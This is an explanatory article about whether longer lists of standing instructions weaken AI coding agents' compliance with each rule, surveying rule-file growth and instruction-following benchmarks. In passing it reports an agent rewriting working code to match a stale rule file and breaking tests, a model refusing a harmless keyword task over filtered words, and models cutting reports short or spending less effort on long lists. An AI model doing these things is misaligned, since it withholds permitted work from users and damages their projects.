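# Do more standing instructions make AI agents follow each one less?

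## What standing instructions are and how they accumulate

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. To repair a program, for example, it opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the output and decides what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot all work this way. Much of the evidence on agents and their rules comes from programming tools like these.

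Such an agent starts each session with no memory of the last one, so its users write down what they would otherwise have to repeat. The harness, the software that loads the model's instructions and runs its tools, gives the model these notes every session. A standing instruction is a rule in these notes that applies to every session or task until someone removes it. "Use two-space indentation" is a standing instruction, while "fix the login page" is a one-off request.

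Standing instructions reach an agent in three main forms. A rule file is a text file of project instructions that the harness loads at the start of a session; Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md, and Codex for one named AGENTS.md. A stored memory is a note saved in one session and loaded into a later one. In Claude Code, the model writes these notes itself. A skill is a document describing a procedure, such as how to release a new version. At first, the model sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it opens the rest when it needs it.

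All of these collections tend to grow. A developer who corrects an agent has good reason to write the correction down, and after a year the agent may start every session with dozens of rules. The question is whether it then follows each rule less faithfully than it would with fewer rules.

### What the model receives in one session

The context window is all the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, or word pieces. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a walkthrough for Claude Code users, follows a single session in a 200,000-token window, in which a developer wants the agent to fix a login fault. The token counts in its May 2026 version are representative.

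Before the developer types anything, the context window holds about 7,850 tokens. The system prompt, which contains the instructions that the agent's maker places ahead of the user's messages, takes up 4,200 of them. The project's rule file takes up 1,800, and the developer's personal rule file, which applies to every project, takes up 320. Notes from earlier sessions use 680, and one-line descriptions of skills use 450. The rest describe the machine and the available tools. The developer's request adds another 45 tokens.

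The rule file reaches the model as a message, not as part of the system prompt. Xu and Wu (2026) reproduce the wording in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Claude Code inserts the file directly after the system prompt, under a preamble telling the model that it "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". Codex wraps AGENTS.md in a tag that marks it as instructions, without the capitalized "MUST". Neither wording guarantees that the model will comply. Anthropic describes the file as context, not enforced configuration, and tells users who need a guarantee to use hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points regardless of what the model decides.

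More rules are added as the agent works. When it opens a file in the project's web interface folder, the harness adds 380 tokens of rules tied to that folder, and opening a test file adds another 290. A skill for committing and pushing code adds its 620 tokens only when the developer calls it near the end. According to Anthropic's guide to skills, that text then stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. The harness also loads an index of stored memories at the start, and the model opens the longer notes when they seem relevant.

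The session ends with compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary to free space. It then rereads the project's rule file and the memory index from disk and restores both in full. Rules tied to a folder disappear until the agent next opens a matching file. The harness restores skills already in use only up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, dropping the oldest first. Of everything users write, the main rule file therefore stays in context most consistently. Anthropic's November 2026 version of the walkthrough keeps this order of events, though the company's newer models accept a million tokens.

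A file of 1,800 tokens fills less than 1% of even the smaller window, so a lack of room would not explain it if a file twice that size weakened compliance in a fresh session.

A rule can also fail because the model never receives it. Claude Code loads a start-up rule file whole unless it exceeds 4 MiB, but it reads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the memory index, whichever comes first. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins the rule files it finds from the project's top folder downwards and stops adding them at 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit. Anyone testing whether a long collection of rules weakens one of them first has to check that the model received the rule.

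### How the collections grow

People usually add a rule after the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic tells users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same error a second time, or when they type a correction they also typed last session. Developers seem to do this. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey by Cai and colleagues of 99 practitioners, who changed their rules mainly to correct the agent's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. Anthropic also recommends periodic pruning, but nothing as annoying as a repeated mistake reminds users to do it.

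*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of the resulting rule files. It covers 2,303 files from 1,925 public code repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex, but files varied widely. A bioinformatics library's file had 21 lines in three sections, while the file for a project building tools for agents had 329 lines in 74 sections. In a sample of 332 files read by hand, about three quarters covered test procedures and about 15% covered security.

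The same researchers found from the edit history that developers had changed 67% of the Claude Code files in more than one commit (a saved change to a project), compared with roughly 60% for the other two tools. Successive edits were typically one to three days apart. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was fewer than 15 words for all three tools. The researchers couldn't tell from word counts whether an edit added a new rule or a longer explanation of an old one, so they also read 100 randomly chosen edits. They found new instructions in 66, reworded instructions in 32 and deleted instructions in at most 19.

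Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions across 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose 226% over its lifetime, and the median file held 39 at the last count. (These totals depend on how one divides text into instructions; another method gives 24 per file.) Most of the instructions that disappeared (67.2%) were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. In 52 files that Chakrabarti compared before and after their first such rewrite, the files grew 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

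According to Chakrabarti, instructions accumulate because adding a rule is easy, but removing one safely is hard once nobody remembers why it is there. If two rules guard against the same error, deleting either one looks harmless, but deleting both brings the error back. To be certain which rules are safe to delete, a maintainer would have to test every subset of the file's instructions. A file of *n* instructions has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 550 billion for 39 instructions. A recorded reason for each instruction would make this search unnecessary, but only 0.9% of the instructions had one.

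A simple model of this growth assumes that maintainers add *A* instructions per commit and that the chance of deleting any given instruction falls steadily as it ages and people forget its purpose. Some fraction *S* of all instructions then survives indefinitely, so after *t* commits the file holds roughly *A* × *S* × *t* of them. The file grows linearly even if the project's needs stay the same. Fitting the model to the repositories gives an *S* of 74.5%, with memory of a rule's purpose halving about every three commits. Chakrabarti also tested a version of another explanation for why deletion becomes rarer with age, that poor rules are removed early and good ones deserve to stay, and found that it fitted the data worse than assuming age has no effect. These histories show only how people edit the files and include no measurements of how agents behaved under them.

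Not all instruction files grow. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had been committed once and never changed. Ghimire and Damian, however, cite a census of 22,854 popular public repositories in which 26.3% had instructions for agents, and maintainers had edited four in five of those sets after creating them. The most likely explanation for the difference is that busy open-source projects keep adding rules, while many company files sit untouched and can go out of date.

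### The claim that longer files weaken compliance

Anthropic's documentation states as fact that Claude follows long instruction files less closely. The page *How Claude remembers your project* recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md file because longer files "consume more context and reduce adherence", a sentence that appears in both the September and late October 2026 versions. Anthropic is more cautious in the October version's troubleshooting advice, where it writes that files over 200 lines "may reduce adherence". Its strongest wording was in the August 2026 version of its best practices guide, which warned that bloated files make Claude "ignore your actual instructions" because important rules "get lost in the noise".

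Other companies also recommend keeping instruction files short, but their limits differ. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, recommends keeping rules under 500 lines, the same figure that Anthropic gives for the main text of a skill. GitHub recommends at most about 1,000 lines per instruction file for Copilot's code reviews. OpenAI's engineers tried a single large AGENTS.md and abandoned it. The recommended limits vary fivefold, so they look more like rules of thumb than a measured threshold. In May, McMillan (2026) observed in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that nobody had tested the guidance then in circulation with a controlled comparison that varied one feature at a time. A 200-line limit would not affect most users, since the median Claude Code file has 485 words and fits comfortably within it.

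"Reduce adherence" can mean several things. The plainest reading is that an agent told to "run the tests before every commit" will do so less often once it has forty other rules. This claim about a single rule should matter most to a safety-minded user, because it implies that each harmless formatting rule they add makes the agent less likely to follow the rule that protects the database.

A different claim is that the agent will less often satisfy all forty-one rules in one piece of work. This can be true even if it runs the tests as often as before, because every added rule is one more thing to get wrong. People who complain that their agent "ignores the file" may be noticing only this drop in perfect compliance.

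If compliance with each rule does fall, the cause could be the number of rules or the length of the text. Advice given in lines cannot separate the two, since forty terse rules may take up less space than ten rules with code examples. GitHub comes closest to separating them. Its list of likely causes includes an overlong file under ignored instructions, and instructions that are "too numerous" under inconsistent reviews. An experimenter can test the two separately by padding a fixed set of rules with irrelevant text, or by fitting more rules into the same length. The distinction matters because tighter wording would help if length is the cause, but a problem caused by the number of rules can only be solved by having fewer of them.

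An agent may follow every rule and still do its job no better, so a high rate of compliance does not show that the rules were worth having. Ghimire and Damian report that Gloaguen and colleagues found agents following explicit instructions well, while rule files brought little or no gain in completed tasks and raised the cost. Following the rules can even do damage. When Xu and Wu gave agents rule files that contradicted the existing code, Codex made the code conform to the rule file in a quarter of its 80 runs. After 17 of these 20 rewrites, the project no longer passed its own tests. A drop in task success therefore does not show that the agent neglected its rules.

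### Counting compliance

Compliance can be measured for individual instructions or for the whole list. Per-instruction compliance is how often the agent follows an instruction, calculated as a share of either the individual instructions or the occasions when one applies. The all-rules rate is the share of responses in which the agent follows every instruction.

If an agent has ten rules that all apply to each of ten responses, it has 100 chances to follow a rule. If it misses five, its per-instruction compliance is 95%. Its all-rules rate, the share of responses that follow every rule, depends on where the misses fall. The rate is 90% if all five are in one response and 50% if they are in five different responses. With twenty rules and ten misses in 200 chances, per-instruction compliance is still 95%, but the all-rules rate is zero if each response contains one miss.

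In real sessions, some rules never apply. If a session has no commit, marking a rule about commits as followed inflates the compliance rate. If ten harder rules are added to an original ten, average compliance will fall even if the agent follows the original ten exactly as often as before. A clean test measures compliance with the same rule in short and long lists, changing only the other rules.

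Testing also requires a way to decide whether the agent followed a rule. This is simplest for verifiable instructions, which a program can check, such as using a given word exactly five times or writing exactly four paragraphs. The approach goes back to IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that pairs instructions with small checking programs. These checks are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only what a program can recognise. A program can confirm that code uses two-space indentation, for example, but not that it follows the instruction "format code properly". Anthropic advises users to write concrete rules like the first because the model follows them more consistently. This suggests that tests built entirely on verifiable instructions may overstate how well agents follow the vaguer rules in real rule files.

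For the rest, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output. Xu and Wu used both a script and a judge model. Their rule files specified one coding convention, such as plain print statements, where the existing code used another, and the script classified each choice the agents made. With no further guidance, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Sol) followed the file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. A script could not check whether an agent had also told the user about the contradiction, because a warning can take any wording, so Claude Opus 5.5 read every final reply and recorded whether it included one.

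A judge model can misread a reply, and its errors are harder to find than a bug in a script. People are imperfect judges too. The two inspectors who labelled those 100 edits for Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues disagreed on 34.

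## Why following every rule at once gets harder as rules are added

As its list of rules grows, an agent can break at least one of them more often even if it follows each rule as reliably as before. Simple probability predicts how often it will follow all of them at once, and that prediction is the baseline for judging any measured drop.

### The baseline

Suppose an agent follows each rule with probability *p*, and breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. Its chance of following two rules is *p* × *p*, and its chance of following all *n* rules is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.99, an agent with 80 rules follows all of them about 45% of the time. If *p* is 0.95, an agent with only 20 rules follows all of them about 36% of the time. To follow all 80 rules in nine responses out of ten, an agent could break each rule only about once in 760 responses.

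Since *p* stays the same in this calculation, a falling all-rules rate does not show that the agent follows any single rule less often. The same arithmetic applies when hospitals count a care bundle (a set of treatments meant to be given together) as delivered only if the patient received every part.

In a real session, *n* is the number of chances the agent has to break a rule, so a rule about indentation adds one for every edit. If each of the 39 instructions in Chakrabarti's median file applied once per session, an agent that followed each one 99% of the time would follow all 39 in about 68% of sessions.

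The formula also assumes that misses are independent. If they tend to fall in the same responses, the share of responses that follow every rule will be higher than *p*ⁿ, and if they tend to fall in different responses, it will be lower. With 20 rules and 95% compliance on each, the formula gives 36%, but the actual share could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

### A steeper fall than the baseline predicts

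In a July experiment reported in *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules at once. Programs checked each essay against every rule. Eliav presented each list of rules in four formats (Markdown, plain text, prose and a table) and put it in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model wrote 20 essays for every combination of format and placement, or 160 essays at each rule count.

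Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied all 10 rules in 93.8% of its essays. If it had followed each rule as often with 40 rules as with 10, it would have satisfied all 40 in about 77% of its essays (0.938⁴), but it did so in 23.8%. The table repeats this calculation for the other models.

| Model | 10 rules, observed | 20 rules, predicted | 20 rules, observed | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
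| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 88% | 75.0% | 77% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 84% | 82.5% | 71% | 31.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 72% | 59.4% | 52% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 53% | 45.0% | 28% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35% | 35.0% | 12% | 9.4% |

With 80 rules, 4 of the 800 essays followed every rule, and none did with 120 or 160. Under the baseline, 60% of Sonnet 5's essays would have followed all 80 rules.

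Chance does not explain a gap this large. Even if Sonnet 5's true rate at 10 rules were 89%, about the lowest value consistent with 160 essays, the baseline would still predict a rate above 60% at 40 rules. Under the baseline, every ten extra rules should also cut the all-rules rate by the same proportion. Sonnet 5's rate at 20 rules was 80% of its rate at 10, but each further ten rules, up to 40, reduced the rate to about 56% of its previous value.

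One possible explanation is that the mix of rules changed as the lists grew. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. All the others required or forbade particular words. The five fixed rules, which Eliav considers harder, made up half of the shortest list and 3% of the longest. This shift would raise average compliance in longer lists, which is why the paper relies on the all-rules rate.

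The shift toward word rules does not explain why Sonnet 5 falls below the baseline. The prediction is lowest if the model never broke a fixed rule at 10 rules, so that every failure came from the five word rules. A list of 40 has 35 word rules, seven times as many, so the prediction in that case is 0.938⁷, or 64%. If the fixed rules caused all the failures, the prediction is 94%. The observed 23.8% is far below both. Qwen 27B seems to match the baseline, but the same reasoning gives a range of predictions from 2% to 59%, so the match may be luck.

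The remaining explanations are that the models became less reliable at following each rule, or that the rules became harder to satisfy together. An essay with a fixed word-count range has limited room for required words, and each forbidden word rules out some of the sentences that could include them. A model could understand and attend to every rule and still fail to find an essay that satisfies all 80.

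When Eliav scored only the five fixed rules, the rate of satisfying all five also fell to roughly zero by the time the list reached 80 rules. These five rules were the same in every list, so the added word rules must have made at least one of them fail. The word-count range is an obvious candidate, because a model trying to fit in dozens of required words may write too much. Relaxing that range while keeping the word rules would help tell the two explanations apart.

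The combination of word rules with limits on length and structure seems the more likely cause of failure at 80, since word rules alone are probably not the cause. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a May 2026 rerun of the IFScale keyword test, found that the best models now lose track at around 2,000 keywords, up from 200–300 a year earlier.

Format made little difference to most models. Switching between Markdown and plain text changed the share of individual rules they followed by no more than about five percentage points at any rule count, and for most models the better format varied with the count. Qwen 35B was the most consistent, doing better with plain text at five of the six counts. Gemini Flash was the large exception, with compliance at 40 rules 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text. Many of its failed responses contained no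 essay, only the end of what looked like a private check of the rules. The table's figure for Gemini at 40 rules pools all four formats, so part of its shortfall comes from these missing essays.

Placement had a somewhat larger effect, but its direction varied by model. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and had no clear effect on Sonnet 5. Claude Code's practice of sending the rule file as a message therefore does not obviously help or hurt Sonnet 5's compliance, at least on this task.

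Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt when it reaches about 40 simultaneous rules. That threshold comes from essays in which every rule applied at once, written by models that newer ones have since outperformed. For a coding agent with 80 rules, only a handful may apply to any one edit.

### Measuring rules alone and together

The baseline assumes that misses are independent and that *p* stays constant as rules are added. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions separately in *When Instructions Multiply*. Their first benchmark, ManyIFEval, gives each of 216 writing tasks from IFEval between one and ten verifiable instructions, such as using exactly two bullet points or avoiding certain words. The second, StyleMBPP, adds between one and six style instructions to each of 500 short Python problems. The researchers kept each task the same as they added instructions, and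 chose instructions that a single response could satisfy together.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on ManyIFEval closely follow the baseline. As the number of instructions rose from one to ten, its average compliance with each instruction fell only from 95% to 93%, but the share of responses that followed every instruction fell from 95% to 48%. The baseline formula also gives 48% (0.93¹⁰). GPT-4o's compliance with each instruction fell further, from 94% to 85%, and only 21% of its responses followed all ten.

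The researchers then predicted the all-rules rate for six models by multiplying the success rates of the individual instructions. Using rates measured with each instruction on its own, the predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 percentage points on average. Using rates measured with all ten present, they were off by only 2 points. On StyleMBPP, the errors with six instructions were 31 points and 1 point. The multiplication therefore works, but the individual rates change when the instructions appear together. Some of the first method's error may be noise, since dividing the single-instruction training examples evenly among ManyIFEval's 15 instruction types would leave only about seven of each.

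An average can also hide which rule is failing. On StyleMBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines under 80 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only instruction, but in 2% when it had five others. Its average compliance with the six instructions was 80%. If it had followed each one independently at that rate, it would have followed all six in about 26% of programs. The actual rate was 1%, because a program that breaks the line limit can't satisfy the whole list. GPT-4o had no such weak point, and it followed all six of the same instructions in 68% of programs.

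To forecast the all-rules rate in practice, Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that uses only the number of instructions. The model is log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *bn*, where *P* is the all-rules rate, *n* is the number of instructions, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the results. Unlike *p*ⁿ, this curve can fall slowly at first and then faster, as Sonnet 5's rate did. On new combinations of instructions, its average error was 2 points for ten instructions on ManyIFEval and 5 points for six on StyleMBPP. About 500 test examples were enough for a stable estimate on ManyIFEval, and about 300 were enough on StyleMBPP.

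Extrapolating to longer lists is less reliable. When a regression was fitted to lists of up to nine instructions, its prediction of the rate at ten was off by 3 points, but when it was fitted to lists of up to five, the prediction was off by 15. Results from short lists are therefore a poor basis for forecasting how an agent will handle a file of 80 rules. The regression also describes how fast the rate falls without explaining why.

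Models that reason before answering did better. With ten ManyIFEval instructions, DeepSeek-R1 had an all-rules rate of 38%, against 19% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning step. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 53% at its lowest reasoning setting to 78% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows it going through the instructions one at a time. (Both Qwen models in the essay experiment ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed to their low scores.)

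How researchers score the responses can change the result as much as the choice of model. With five instructions, the all-rules rate was 57.4% when programs checked the responses and 81.5% when GPT-4o judged them. With ten, the rates were 21.3% and 65.7%. GPT-4o missed so many failures that the measured drop was about 16 points instead of 36.

### Prompts from real agents

The prompts of working agents are longer and messier than these lists. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pairs the system prompts of 50 agents, including Cursor and Manus, with user requests to make 707 test cases. The average case has 1,723 words and 11.9 instructions, some of which apply only under certain conditions or concern tool use. In the May 2025 results, QwQ-32B had the highest rate of following every instruction in a case, at 27.2%, and o1-mini followed the highest share of individual instructions, at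 59.8%.

The baseline is far too low here. At 59.8% per instruction, the formula predicts that o1-mini would satisfy all of an average 11.9 instructions about 0.2% of the time, but it followed every instruction in 26.9% of cases. Part of the difference arises because the number of instructions varies, and a prompt with few is much easier to satisfy than one with the average number. The researchers also left out conditional instructions whose condition never arose, so the real *n* was often smaller than 11.9. Misses were probably also concentrated in certain responses.

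Rates of following every rule were close to zero for prompts of more than 6,000 words. The longest prompts came from different agents with different tasks, so these rates don't show that length or the number of rules caused the failures. Some of the scores also depend on GPT-4o as a judge, which was very lenient on ManyIFEval.

Newer results on this benchmark are scarce. As of March 2026, AgentIF's leaderboard still listed only the models from the original test. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, May 2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 followed 66.1% of individual instructions, compared with 58.5% for GPT-4o. It did not report how often either model followed every instruction at once.

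The best recent figures on following every rule at once come from coding agents. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) gave 11 models 100 software projects, each lasting about seven rounds of requests. Each round had about 13 instructions, some from a rule file and some from the user. GLM-5.2 had the best results in Claude Code. It followed 80.4% of instructions overall and all of them in 12.7% of rounds. That 12.7% is also above the baseline's prediction of about 6%, though by much less than o1-mini's result.

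Models can rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 78.6% of individual instructions and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 71.0%, yet Gemini completed 11.1% of rounds without a miss, compared with 8.7% for Claude. Gemini did unusually well in the first two rounds and much worse later, so its misses were more concentrated.

The chance of a grading error, like the chance of an agent error, grows with each added instruction. The benchmark's automatic checks agreed with human inspectors on about 92% of instructions. If the errors are independent, roughly two thirds of rounds with 13 instructions will contain at least one wrong verdict. A round in which the agent follows all 13 counts as a success only if every verdict is correct, so the reported rates of following every rule are probably somewhat too low.

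## How compliance with a single instruction changes as the count rises

Researchers score each instruction separately and track the share that a model follows as the list grows. Results vary widely between tests, which ask for very different things. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words when a prompt listed 5,000 of them, but in another test it followed only 53% of its instructions when there were 12. Comparing the tests helps show which rules a model is likely to follow less often in a long file.

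### Required words in a business report

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) built IFScale to test models on very long lists of instructions. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, they asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 required words. They took the words from annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, removed near-synonyms, and kept the 500 that were hardest for a small language model to predict.

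For each run, the researchers drew words at random from this vocabulary and gave the model one line per word, each telling it to include that exact word. They raised the count in steps of ten and ran each count five times. A program then searched the report for every word, ignoring capitalization but rejecting plurals and other variants. If a model refused, returned a bare list of words or wrote something that a judge model rated incoherent, they asked again. Without the coherence requirement, a model could satisfy every instruction by copying out the list.

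With 500 required words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of them (the paper's summary gives 68%). The researchers sorted the declines into three shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 showed threshold decay, staying nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then falling quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined linearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout showed exponential decay, falling early and then levelling off. The table gives the percentage of required words that one model of each kind included.

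| Model | Shape | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning) | Threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's row works out to about 39 words included out of 50, 43 out of 100, 42 out of 250 and 43 out of 500. It took between 10 and 12 seconds to write each report. Most likely, it wrote a report of ordinary length every time and fitted in about 40 of the words. If so, its compliance rate had no minimum level and would keep halving each time the list doubled.

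Some reasoning models also seem to have put less work into the longest lists. At its medium setting, o4-mini spent 436 seconds on each report with 250 required words and included 86.8% of them. With 500 required words, it spent 29 seconds and included 34.4%. When o3 was given 500 required words, its reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so to include them all, roughly every third word would have had to come from the list. Part of the fall at 500 therefore came from short reports, which don't necessarily mean that the model lost track of the list.

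The researchers counted omissions, where a required word was missing, and modifications, where the model used a variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". With short lists, many models made the two errors about equally often. With lists of 500 words, omissions outnumbered modifications by about 5 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 35 to 1 for Llama 4 Scout. A modification shows that the instruction influenced the text. An omission could mean that the model lost track of the word or ran out of room.

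Models missed words late in the list more often than early ones, but mainly in lists of middling length. With 100 words, GPT-4.1 mini missed words in the last third of the list 3.4 times as often as words in the first third. With 500, the ratio was 1.6. Across models, the imbalance peaked at around 150 to 200 words. Beyond 300, most ratios fell towards 1.0 to 1.5 as errors spread over the whole list. An exception was Claude Opus 4, which missed early words more often than late ones in lists of 100 words, although it made few errors at that length.

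### The 2026 rerun

Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, first repeated the original test on three of the original models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their curves had the same shapes as before, and their scores were within 3 percentage points of the 2025 results for short lists and within about 10 points for lists of 500 words. An easier test therefore can't explain why newer models did so much better.

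The newer models included every word on the 500-word list, so Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary, eventually to 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, and GPT-5.5 included 99% over the same range, except for one dip at 4,000.

Several of the failures were refusals or incomplete reports that had little to do with forgetting. Claude Opus 4.7 often returned a refusal, apparently because words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" in the same prompt set off a safety filter. Longer lists were more likely to contain such a combination. Arize removed suspect words from the vocabulary but still had to retry many requests. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all its available output on reasoning and produced little or no visible report. GPT-5.5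 sometimes began a report and then stopped, with a note that the full version would not fit within practical limits. A half-finished report is harder to detect than a refusal because the user has to read it to the end to discover what is missing.

Arize published the rerun on its company blog, and some of the results rest on very few runs. It made 92 calls to GPT-5.5, including trial runs, so one or two unfinished reports could have caused the dip at 4,000. The tests also predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the best models today can probably handle even longer lists.

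Arize concludes that developers no longer need to limit their skill documents to 200 instructions. It adds that including named items is only a proxy for following instructions in general, so the result is evidence that long skill documents can work but doesn't prove that a model will follow everything in them.

### The cost of one more rule

Keyword tests have the same weakness as Eliav's essays, since each added item also makes the text harder to write. Kutomanov (2026) therefore argues in *Instruction Capacity* that a falling score in such a test mixes the effect of having more instructions with the difficulty of satisfying them together.

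Kutomanov's own test separates the two by using text with no meaning. The model receives random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", and it has to replace every "lake" with "stone" and change nothing else. Each rule affects only its own word, so no rule makes another harder to follow. A program compares the answer with the correct one word by word and scores each replacement separately. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini 2,958 of these tasks, with up to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, which produced 642,430 scored replacements.

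Like the regression that Harada and colleagues fitted, Kutomanov's statistical model works with log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is now the probability that one replacement is correct. With *n* rules in the list, the log-odds for the rule in position *r* are roughly

*L* − 0.43 log₂ *n* − 0.041 (*r*⁰·⁷⁴ − 1),

where *L* covers everything else: the length of the text, how far the model has got through it, how densely the replacements occur, and the difficulty of the particular task.

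The term with *n* comes close to measuring how the number of rules affects compliance with a single rule, at least for this model. If the list doubles and a rule stays in the same position, the odds of applying it correctly fall by about 35%. Accuracy on a replacement that was correct 95% of the time would drop to about 92.5%. Accuracy on one that was correct 99.9% of the time would hardly change.

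A rule's position in the list also matters. Compliance barely fell across the first eight positions, but the odds of compliance for rules in positions 65 to 128 were about 65% lower than for the first rule. Kutomanov shuffled the order of the rules, so harder word pairs at the end of the list do not explain the drop.

The share of words that needed replacing had a much larger effect than the number of rules. With eight rules and a text built from eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer. Going from rare replacements to a text in which every word changes lowered the log-odds of success by about 9, compared with about 3 for going from one rule to 128. This is encouraging for a coding agent whose rule file is long but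 mostly irrelevant to any one edit.

Kutomanov summarizes these results in a single figure, instruction capacity. For GPT-4o mini, it is 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct under the easiest conditions (a short text, the start of the answer and rare replacements) and 18 to 19 rules when every word needs replacing.

The capacity works better as an index for comparing models than as a safe length for a list. Under the easiest conditions, the log-odds start at 18.8 and can fall by 13.8 before the expected success rate drops to 95%. Kutomanov calculates the capacity by adding up the reductions due to the position of every rule in the list until they use up that margin. By the 37th rule, the length of the list has lowered the log-odds by about 2.2 and the positions together by about 11. But no single replacement is subject to that combined reduction. For the 37th rule in a list of 37, the formula above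 gives a total reduction of less than 3 and a success rate well over 99%. Kutomanov acknowledges that the capacity is not the point at which individual replacements fall to 95%.

The index so far covers one small model, GPT-4o mini, from July 2024. In IFScale, that model included 65.6% of the required words when given 50 and 10.4% when given 500, while the models in Arize's rerun had perfect scores at 500. Kutomanov sees no reason to assume that larger or newer models follow the same formulas, let alone the same numbers. The GPT-4o mini experiment would have cost about $6 at list prices, but Kutomanov estimates that testing GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the same way would cost up to $9,500 each. This is mainly because they cost far more per token, and partly because their longer maximum answers allow longer texts.

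GPT-4o mini also lost its place in the text in a third of the tasks, skipping or merging lines or stopping early. The program then marked all later replacements as wrong. These failures were more common with longer texts and denser replacements, but once Kutomanov accounted for both, the number of rules made no difference to how often they happened.

### Twelve constraints on one short text

Newer models scored much lower on a test with far shorter lists of instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints on a short piece of writing. The test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, draws on 36 types of constraint, such as including or avoiding a given word, writing an exact number of paragraphs, or making each sentence longer than the last. One program checks every constraint, and another rejects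 combinations that no text could satisfy.

Averaged over all 15 models, the share of individual constraints followed was close to 72.0% × 0.922ⁿ⁻¹, where *n* is the number of constraints. Each added constraint therefore reduced compliance to about 92% of its previous level, and with eight constraints compliance was about 41%. The models differed widely, as these rates of compliance with individual constraints show.

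| Model | 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 6 constraints | 9 constraints | 12 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 85.8% | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 71.7% | 45.9% | 26.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 54.6% | 47.3% | 41.9% | 37.3% |

Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints. That threshold is based on the all-rules rate, specifically the smallest number of constraints at which a model satisfies all of them less than half the time. This number was seven for GPT-5.5, six for Claude Opus 4.7, four for Gemini 3.1 Pro and three or fewer for the other 12 models. "Five or six" therefore describes the two strongest models, and a stricter standard than half would give a lower figure even for them. Compliance with individual constraints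 declines without a sudden break.

The reported decline also differs between versions of the work. In a conference abstract covering 30 types of constraint and 14 models, Vasileva reported that performance levelled off at about 16%. In the fuller version from August, the average curve did not level off this way.

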